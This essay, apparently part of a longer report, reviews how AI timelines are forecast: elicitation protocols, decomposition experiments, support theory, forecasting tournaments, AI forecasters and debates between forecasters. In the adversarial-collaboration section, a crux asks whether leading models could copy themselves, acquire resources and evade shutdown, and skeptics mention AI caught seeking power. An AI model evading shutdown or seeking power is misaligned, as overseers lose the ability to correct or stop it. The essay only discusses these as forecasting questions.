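SHELF and IDEA are protocols for collecting estimates from groups of experts. SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework) starts with a dossier of evidence. Each expert privately gives a plausible range, a median and quartiles. A facilitator then shows everyone's answers, the experts discuss why they differ, and the group agrees on the distribution that an impartial observer might hold after listening to them. IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence in the range. The experts discuss the anonymous answers and privately estimate again, and the facilitator averages the new estimates.

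Neither protocol strictly puts mechanisms first, because the experts give private estimates before they discuss their reasons. This order keeps a confident colleague from swaying everyone's first estimate. Researchers who tested IDEA mostly found the second estimates more accurate than the first. But the experts had heard one another by then, so those tests can't show how writing out a mechanism affects the accuracy of someone working alone.

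For example, if asked directly, a forecaster might give a median date of mid 2035 for the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire programming staff. A mechanism-first interview with the same person might go like this.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What determines how soon AI can replace the programmers? | The length of task it can complete reliably |
| How long a task can it complete now, with 80% reliability? | 3.1 hours |
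| How long a task would it need to complete? | 2,000 hours, about a working year |
| How many months does each doubling take? | 5 |
| What date follows? | Spring 2030 |
| What does this leave out, and what is your median now? | Delays in gathering training data; 2032 |

The 3.1 hours is METR's May 2026 measurement of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Getting from there to 2,000 hours takes 9.3 doublings, or 47 months at the forecaster's current doubling time. The direct answer of 2035 implies that each doubling will take nearly a year, more than twice as long as the forecaster says it takes now. The forecaster may expect a slowdown, or one of the answers may be careless. Asking only for the date would have hidden the conflict, though noticing it doesn't show which answer to trust.

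### Experiments on splitting a quantity

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, had people estimate quantities such as the number of packs of Polaroid film used in the United States in a year. They concluded that splitting a quantity into factors usually improved accuracy and rarely reduced it.

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reexamined that experiment and a similar one from 1988, and found that the benefit of decomposition depended on the kind of quantity being estimated. They measured error as the factor by which an estimate was too high or too low, so a perfect estimate scores 1. In the 1988 experiment, on six problems with very large and uncertain answers, direct estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 99 and decomposed ones by a factor of 3. On five problems with smaller answers that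 people broadly agreed on, such as the number of physicians, decomposition raised the typical error from 1.8 to 2.3.

They then ran their own experiment with 280 people who had answered advertisements in a university newspaper. They randomly assigned each person to estimate the quantities directly or from parts.

| Quantity (American unless stated) | Error when estimated directly | Error when estimated from parts |
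|---|---|---|
| Auto accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20 | 16 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
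| Number of presidents so far | 1.2 | 1.4 |

For the six large quantities, the median improvement is about fourfold if you divide one error factor by the other. MacGregor and Armstrong describe it as about twentyfold, which is generous, because they subtracted the factors instead. Only the first three rows show a statistically significant gain.

Breaking the question about Argentine immigrants into parts worked badly because the parts were no easier to guess than the total. People typically got one of them, the population of the United States, wrong by a factor of two. Errors in the same direction also compound when the parts are multiplied. If someone overestimates two factors by 20% each, the product is 44% too high. A later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, repeats the warning that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

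Other tests had mixed results. MacGregor and Armstrong cite a 1993 experiment by Stephen Hora and colleagues in which decomposition helped with three quantities of at least eight digits. The same year, Max Henrion and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy or calibration, although their participants said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole.

In the 1994 experiment, decomposition made people a little less overconfident. People who estimated directly expected 38.9% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, and 10.9% did. People who broke the question into parts expected 32.6%, and 9.0% did. The gap was smaller because their expectations were lower, even though slightly fewer of their answers were close to the truth.

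An AI arrival date is highly uncertain, which favors decomposition, but it is also a small number, and splitting it can introduce quantities far more extreme than the date itself. Cotra's biological anchors report based the date on the training compute required, and her estimates of that compute differed by a factor of $10^{17}$. At the 8.4-fold yearly growth used earlier, a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by only 13 months, but an error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the whole wait.

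*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that a critic, Crox, found that both Cotra and Tom Davidson had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute. Because they had given separate figures for spending, the price of computing and better algorithms, Crox could compare each with what happened. If a forecast had given only a date of 2050, a critic could have said only that progress was ahead of schedule. Breaking a forecast into parts can therefore make it easier to correct, even when it doesn't make the first attempt more accurate.

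Breaking a probability into conditional ones removes little random error. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a general expression for how errors in the parts carry over into the total. Take forecaster A from earlier, who gave a 60% chance of faster research, an 80% chance of AI by 2032 in that case and a 20% chance otherwise. If each answer has an independent random error of 10 points, the combined forecast has one of

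$$\sqrt{(0.6 \times 10)^2 + (0.6 \times 10)^2 + (0.4 \times 10)^2} \approx 9.4 \text{ points}$$

The first 0.6 is the difference between A's two conditional forecasts, and the other two weights are the chances of the two cases. A direct forecast with the same random error would be about as good. If excitement about a new model, for example, raises all three answers by 10 points, the combined forecast is 16 points too high.

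### Reasons for and reasons against

In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published two experiments on general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. In the first, people listed reasons for and against each answer before choosing one. Their confidence then matched their accuracy much better than it did without the lists. In the second, people chose an answer and then wrote a reason. Writing a reason against their choice improved calibration, while writing one for it made no difference.

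Stephen Hoch found something similar for forecasts in 1985, when he asked business students to predict how their job searches would go. Students who thought of reasons an outcome might not happen predicted more accurately, while thinking of reasons it might happen did not help. But asking for too many reasons can have the opposite effect. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker had people list either two or ten ways a past event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten thought the actual outcome was more inevitable, apparently because they struggled to come up with that many.

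If a survey asks people to describe the mechanism behind their AI date, most will presumably describe one that supports it. For example, someone who says 2029 will explain self-improvement, while someone who says 2060 will explain bottlenecks. Neither has done what helped in these experiments, so it would be better to ask them for the most plausible mechanism that would make their date wrong.

Forecasters can also learn from past frequencies without any mechanism. In a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by the American government, Barbara Mellers and colleagues randomly gave some forecasters training in probability and others training in thinking through scenarios. They reported in 2014 that the probability training, which taught people to look up how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates, improved accuracy more.

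Causal diagrams have been tested less. Kevin Korb and colleagues found in 2020 that groups using BARD, a program for building Bayesian networks together, solved problems about evidence and probability better than individuals working without it. The groups also had the advantage of working together, and the problems had known answers, unlike a question about AI in 2035.

### How detail raises a probability

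People can judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than one of the events in it. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave questions to professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and typically answered 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. They typically answered 0.47%, over three times as high, even though both events can't happen unless relations are suspended. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the suspension that the first group hadn't thought of.

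A month-by-month scenario of AI automating its own research could lead readers to raise their forecasts. That is legitimate if the scenario shows them a route to superintelligence they had overlooked, but each added detail makes that exact story less probable.

*Support theory*, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains why a list of routes raises a probability even without a story. People judge descriptions of events, the theory holds, and the probability they give depends on how much evidence each description brings to mind:

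$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

Here $s(A)$ is the support for hypothesis $A$ and $s(B)$ is the support for its alternative. Splitting a description into specific cases usually increases its total support. In one experiment, people put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58% on average. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%.

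Suppose a forecaster assigns 3 units of support to AGI arriving by 2032 and 7 to it not arriving, which gives a probability of 30%. An interviewer then asks about three routes to AGI, namely larger models, a new training method and AI that automates research, and the forecaster assigns 1.5 units to each.

| What the interviewer lists | Support for arrival | Support against | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
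| Nothing | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Three routes to AGI | 4.5 | 7 | 39% |
| Three obstacles | 3 | 10.5 | 22% |
| Both | 4.5 | 10.5 | 30% |

The interviewer can move the forecast by 17 points without offering any evidence. A survey that first asks about self-improvement would therefore tend to produce earlier dates than one that first asks about chip shortages and clinical trials, even from the same people. Listing both sides at similar length reduces the problem, although someone still has to judge what counts as similar. Letting forecasters write their own lists at least prevents the researcher's choice of mechanisms from influencing the answer.

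### How multiplication lowers it

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders went to the other extreme in a 2023 essay, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They estimated probabilities for ten conditions, including the invention of the right algorithms (60%), cheap enough computing (16%), cheap robots (60%) and no war that derails progress (70%). Multiplying all ten gave 0.4%.

They meant each number as the probability of a step given that the earlier steps had succeeded, so multiplying the numbers is valid. But people find such probabilities hard to estimate. To estimate the eighth step, they have to imagine a world in which seven hard things have already gone right, and that world is probably more favorable to the eighth than ours appears to be.

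Suppose an event needs eight steps, and each has an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, the event has a 17% chance. But suppose instead that AI progress is either easy or hard, with even odds, and that each step has a 98% chance in the easy case and a 62% chance in the hard one. The average for each step is still 80%, yet the chance of all eight is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.98^8 + 0.62^8) \approx 44\%$$

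A forecaster who uses the unconditional 80% for every step underestimates the event's probability by a factor of 2.6. A list of required steps can also leave out ways around them, which lowers the product further. Someone who wants a particular answer can usually lower the product by adding a step, or raise it just as easily by merging two. Asking forecasters to estimate the overall probability directly as well gives them a chance to notice when the product is implausible.

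### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

None of those experiments concerned AI. The best early record of how experts and generalists forecast AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the superforecasters' inputs that Hadshar put into Epoch's model. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and the Forecasting Research Institute offered rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Participants made forecasts alone before they debated mechanisms in teams.

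By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do at mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
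| Score reached on MMLU, a test across many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would together be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But they aren't independent, since one faster trend could produce all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four.

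The tournament's climate questions suggest that the experts were closer on AI because they expected more technological progress in both AI and climate technology, and AI happened to progress fast, rather than because they understood the mechanism better. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

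Individual members of both groups also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not beat the extended trend either. This is partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Still, anyone who claims that explaining a mechanism improves forecasts should have to show that the resulting forecasts beat an extended trend.

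### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The same institute has surveyed a larger group since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this panel, known as LEAP, which has 339 experts from universities, AI companies, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each month they answer five or six questions. They give a median and quartiles for most uncertain quantities and explain every forecast in writing. Human and AI judges score the explanations, and the best ones win prizes. The institute keeps the scoring criteria secret so that panelists can't tailor their explanations to them.

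Panelists in LEAP's first three surveys wrote 1.7 million words of reasons, which the researchers used to identify the arguments behind fast and slow forecasts. LEAP also sometimes uses mechanisms to create questions. One of its researchers explains under *Introducing LEAP* that panelists listed AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, and the team turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next survey. Because the panelists thought of these mechanisms themselves, the researchers are less likely to steer the answers with their own list.

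Forecasters can give similar numbers for opposite reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panelists attributed high company valuations and rapid data center construction to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in enormous revenue.

LEAP's early results look much like the tournament's. In a survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together already solved 3, so the jump in ability was smaller than it looks. In a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert forecast that METR's time horizon at 80% reliability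 would be 3.4 hours at the end of that year. Before that survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

The panel's experts had also given AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, though a quarter of them put the chance below 30%. People had solved one of these seven famous mathematics problems. AI proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. A 60% forecast is respectable for something that happened, but the proof came fourteen years before the deadline.

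In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. Together, these figures give a 40% chance by 2050, so the median without that condition would be later, in the late 2050s. The survey also covered factors that could enable or block AGI by 2040. Because every panelist gives both forecasts and reasons, LEAP provides no way to tell whether giving reasons improved the forecasts.

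Some AI forecasts have been fairly accurate rather than too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that most forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 came close, although one was 20 points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back after six years at a survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones, and judged the overall result about right. Because that survey asked for dates, it suggests that asking for dates first can work reasonably well, at least over a period when progress roughly matches expectations.

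### AI forecasters that split questions

AI systems can try different ways of answering the same question without getting tired or remembering their last answer. They also now forecast well enough for the results to matter. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested language models on 464 questions from Metaculus and found that the best ones scored better than the site's human crowd but well below a group of experts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that a team of ten bots trailed ten professional forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier.

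Splitting a question into sub-questions appears to make AI forecasters slightly more accurate. In a 2026 experiment on automatically generated questions about real events, AI agents that first worked through sub-questions had an average Brier score of 0.132, about 6% better than the 0.141 of agents that didn't. (The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better.) Some of the improvement may come from the extra research that sub-questions prompt, which would help even a forecaster with no model of causes.

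Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system, built by a company called Torchcast, that took the top three places on a preliminary ranking. Several AI agents analyze the question, gather evidence and generate different perspectives before the system settles on a probability. The high scores alone don't show how much those steps contribute, and nobody outside the company can tell without comparing the system to a version that skips them. *AI forecasting in 2026* stresses a further risk, that in tests on past events the answer can leak into the material the AI reads.

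Mechanism-first methods often rely on conditional forecasts, which may be a weak point for AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI forecasters significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Newer models have probably improved, but the institute is still preparing a benchmark to measure the improvement. AI forecasters have also had the same blind spot about AI as people. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

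### A trial for AI dates

To test whether asking for mechanisms first makes forecasts of AI dates more accurate, researchers would have to randomly assign people to give either the mechanism or the date first for the same event. Neither the tournament nor LEAP did this. The AI Impacts survey came closer, because the people who estimated when all occupations would be automated had first done so for several particular jobs. But the comparison question was about all tasks, which is a different event, so the effect of considering particular jobs first remains unknown.

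A trial could ask three groups to forecast the date of the same event, using the same definition. The first group would give a date and then explain it. The second would write down what drives and limits progress, estimate each factor, see the date those estimates imply and then give a final date. The third would spend as much time as the second, but would read background facts before giving a date. Without this third group, any benefit might come simply from thinking for longer. Within the second group, some people should write their own list of causes and others should receive a balanced list in shuffled order.

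By the rule of thumb used earlier for clinical trials, $16/d^2$ per group, such a trial needs 400 people in each of its three groups to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. With the tournament's 169 participants split into two groups, it could reliably have detected only a difference of 0.44 or more. With LEAP's experts and superforecasters together, it could detect a difference of 0.28. LEAP already asks about dates and about the factors that enable or block AGI, so its researchers could start by randomizing the order of those questions.

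Researchers could see at once whether asking for mechanisms first changes forecasters' dates. To find out whether it improves accuracy, they would have to use related questions that resolve within a year or two. For events decades away, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose *reciprocal scoring*, in which teams of highly accurate forecasters try to predict each other's median. This provides feedback within days, and they note that it tracks ordinary accuracy closely in the short run. But superforecasters have tended to be wrong in the same direction on AI benchmarks, and reciprocal scoring would have rewarded those shared errors.

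The outcome would also depend on when the trial took place. Any technique that made people expect more AI progress would have looked good between 2022 and 2026, whether or not it improved their reasoning. Researchers could guard against this by including questions on which people tend to expect too much, such as those about the clean-energy technologies in the tournament, and by repeating the trial when conditions have changed. Alexander describes the institute's experiments with *Freeciv*, a strategy game that can run many times from the same saved position. Researchers could use such a game to test AI forecasters, comparing their mechanism-first and date-first forecasts against the whole range of possible outcomes instead of the single outcome available from the history of AI.

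## Whether open discussion of mechanisms brings forecasters together

Forecasters who explain their mechanisms to someone who disagrees might end up with closer dates, understand each other better, or agree on what evidence would settle the matter. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, two forecasters can describe each other's models accurately and remain thirty years apart, or settle on the same date without learning why they used to differ.

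Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament did not change the forecasts of experts or superforecasters much. Some readers blamed the format, because participants had to debate AI alongside many other questions and some may have barely encountered the arguments about AI before. The Forecasting Research Institute responded with a smaller, more intensive study.

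### Eight weeks of debate about AI risk

The new study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposed views work together to find out why they differ. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover) by 2100. A version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

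The skeptics read introductory material on AI risk and questioned specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. They had to summarize each other's views and then look for a *crux*, a question whose answer would change a forecast.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast before | 0.10% | 25% |
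| Median forecast after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Average forecast before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Average forecast after | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The debate probably caused little of this change. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like it came from an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so it can't separate the effect of the debate from the effect of the news.

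The camps understood each other fairly well. In a final survey, both sides listed the best arguments for each position, and the lists largely matched. For example, both knew that the skeptics thought killing every human would be very hard. But Rosenberg and colleagues judged the match themselves, and some participants complained that the other camp had misunderstood them. A stricter test would ask outsiders to guess which camp had written each list. Even so, ignorance of the other side's case is a poor explanation for a 20-point gap after so many hours.

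Adversarial collaborations often improve understanding without winning either side over. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers 29 scholars who had completed 13 such projects between them in various fields. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. The most common result was a better grasp of the problem, with no clear winner. These figures may make the method look more successful than it is, because the sample leaves out everyone who gave up partway.

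### Why the best cruxes settled so little

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by 5%.

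Part of the reason is that a forecaster's possible later probabilities have to average out to the present one. Someone who gives an event a 0.1% chance can consistently allow at most a 10% chance of later moving to 1% or higher, since that alone would account for the whole 0.1%. This limit matters less for arrival dates. Someone who gives AI a 16% chance of arriving by 2032 can allow up to a 32% chance of later moving to 50%.

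The camps also cared about different questions. Both gave a 5% chance that researchers would find a theoretical solution to the alignment problem (how to make AI act as people intend) by 2030. If researchers found one, the median concerned participant's forecast of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2%, and the median skeptic's wouldn't change. The skeptics cared more about new lethal technologies and AI caught seeking power. Learning whether American economic growth would average 4% until 2030, a popular topic in debates about AI, would change neither median.

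A dispute about evidence underlies this disagreement. The concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics distrusted such arguments and wanted demonstrations. Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* cautions that adversarial collaboration is likely to work less well when people disagree about what counts as valid evidence. The skeptics also tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived.

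### How much of the risk dispute was about dates

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against poor engagement as an explanation. Differences in near-term expectations explained little, while differences in long-term expectations and deeper differences in worldview explained more.

The camps' forecasts were much closer when they looked further ahead. Over the next thousand years, the median skeptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable, and the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance. The concerned group put most of that probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the whole period. Their dispute about whether AI is dangerous was therefore partly about when the harm would happen.

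The skeptics and the concerned participants hardly disagreed about whether AI would become very capable this century. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%.

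Those answers suggest that part of the disagreement was about what happens after AI becomes capable, as it was among the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey. The camps may still have disagreed about when AI will become capable, since two people can both give a 90% chance by 2100 but have medians of 2035 and 2070. Rosenberg and colleagues list how long AI will take to far surpass humans in all relevant domains as one of the main sources of disagreement. The date of displacement also depends on how displacement is defined, and it is hard to define. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether people would count as displaced if they chose to follow AI advisers that really represented their interests.

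The probabilities of extinction don't apply to arrival dates, but the finding that forecasters came to understand each other without closing the gap might. An advantage of debating dates is that forecasters can watch some of the disputed progress happen.

### A three-hour conversation about dates

In *AI Timelines*, a debate published in 2023, Habryka asked Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Because all three answered the same question, differences in how they defined the event could explain less of the gap than they usually do.

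Kokotajlo and Cotra used models with the same mechanism, in which growing computing power and better algorithms lead to AI that speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo thought training would need much less computing power than Cotra did. He no longer put much weight on comparisons with the brain, and he expected that after a lot of practice on short tasks, AI would need only a little on long ones. Cotra pointed out that AI was weak at learning unfamiliar things and handling strange inputs. She thought developers could work around both problems, but that this would take more scale and tinkering. Kokotajlo felt they agreed qualitatively and disagreed quantitatively, and Cotra accepted that description.

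They also handled unexpected delays differently. Kokotajlo would add about three years to a forecast, while Cotra and Erdil would multiply it. If a plan seems to need ten years, adding three gives 13 and doubling gives 20, and the difference grows the further away the event is. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps but not when they extend a measured trend.

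Erdil's disagreement was of another kind. He gave only even odds that a model like theirs had captured most of what mattered, and said that if he fully accepted it he would more or less agree with Cotra. Suppose that Cotra's model gave an 80% chance of the event within 40 years. Erdil would then reach his own 50% by giving it a 20% chance if the model was wrong:

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$$

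So most of the 27-year gap between their forecasts came from how much he trusted the model. Better estimates of the inputs wouldn't have closed that gap, because he already accepted her estimates for the case where the model was right.

Near the end, Kokotajlo described a fast scenario running from 2024 to 2026, and all three gave the probability they would assign to AGI by 2027 if they saw each stage happen.

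| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| A model better than GPT-4 can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| It becomes a popular assistant that works unattended | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| A larger model plays some new games decently at once | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Millions treat AI as a coworker, and AI researchers are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
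| AI does nearly all the work of research at its company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

The gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil grows from 44 points to 60 over the first four stages of the scenario and disappears only at the last. That agreement depended partly on the wording of the last stage, which Erdil had read to mean that AI was running the whole laboratory. When Cotra questioned this, Erdil said that if AI did only the research, he might raise his 30% only slightly or not at all.

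The three found a more promising test. Erdil said he would probably move substantially toward Cotra's view if an AI trained on some kinds of video game quickly became decent at an unfamiliar kind. Something similar has since happened with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Whether this meets Erdil's condition depends on how much the model had practiced on similar games. Cotra had pointed out this ambiguity in the scenario.

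By early 2025 Erdil had moved from 40 years to 30, and Kokotajlo still said 2027. Cotra's forecast had become much shorter. It was close to that of a commenter who had taken the geometric mean of her old forecast and Kokotajlo's, about seven years. Neither Cotra nor Erdil credited the conversation for their change. Cotra had expected a set of benchmarks to last two to three years, and they seemed likely to last half as long. Erdil was most struck by AI companies' revenue. But because Erdil had described the future he expected, others could check his view against events. He had thought AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years, and it took less than two.

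Kokotajlo later ran similar exercises with other people. He reported that they found writing out their own median scenario more valuable than discussing it, and the later sessions mostly dropped the discussion.

### Agreement between *AI 2027* and its critics

A longer exchange produced much more agreement, though only about the near future. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues set out the views they shared with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Several of them had looked for strong near-term disagreements at a workshop that summer and were surprised to find none.

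The two sides still differed widely about the longer run. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. The other three gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can. AI Futures Project had earlier traced the dispute to whether AI would enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. Forecasters who disagree about whether such a loop will happen can still predict much the same world until it starts.

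Several of the shared predictions in the Asterisk essay can already be tested. Both sides thought that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3. Astra's scores suggest that this was about right or too cautious. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). This gives some support to Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about such tests.

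Both sides also predicted that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. For theoretical computer science, at least, the prediction proved wrong within a year. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refuted a long-standing hypothesis about how hard a basic logic problem is, and an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. The essay does not limit its prediction to laboratory science, where the slow steps remain.

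It is too early to judge their prediction that AI might still fail at ordinary errands, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029. They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely". A year later they largely no longer agreed on this, because METR's findings at Anthropic had led Lifland and his colleagues to give Top-Expert-Dominating AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown. The two sides had agreed about the 2020s partly because the essay was written when the *AI 2027* side's forecast dates were at their latest.

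The essay ended with a promise to develop metrics that would show which future was coming, but a joint set doesn't seem to have appeared yet. Kapoor and Narayanan now plan to use their new organization to measure progress toward self-improvement, while the AI Futures Project tracks it with its own model.

### The point where researchers' accounts part

AI researchers who had never debated one another showed a similar pattern. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole projects. Their predictions diverged on what would happen once AI could develop AI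 by itself.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to that point, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Both optimists and skeptics thought having good ideas would be harder to automate than carrying them out, though two interviewees thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. Eleven of the 25 interviewees discussed computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

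Where the interviewees work may explain some of the split. One said that raising an intelligence explosion in academic circles risked making you look like "a bit of a crackpot", while people inside the companies said their leaders encouraged such conversations. People who believe in an intelligence explosion may also be more likely to join AI companies. The companies have a financial interest in optimism, but their staff also see new results first. Participants generally said their colleagues agreed with them, so ten people from one company may provide far fewer than ten independent opinions.

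The interviewers asked what would change people's minds, and many answers were about observable events. Eight mentioned better coding, often meaning that AI could complete longer tasks alone. Five mentioned demonstrations such as competition mathematics or a new algorithm. AI has since produced results of both kinds, so a second round of interviews could show whether people changed their minds as they said they would.

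Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found through personal contacts, so the sample was far from random. One researcher did the main coding of the transcripts alone, and Claude sorted participants into the categories used to compare companies and universities. The numbers are therefore a rough guide to which arguments are common, and can't be used to estimate what AI researchers believe.

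### Whether explaining a mechanism moderates opinion

In a well-known psychology paper, *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013), Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain in detail how a political policy worked. People then rated their own understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for their preferences did not moderate them. If explanation affected forecasts the same way, asking people how AI would improve itself, or how bottlenecks would stop it, might move the earliest dates later and the latest dates earlier.

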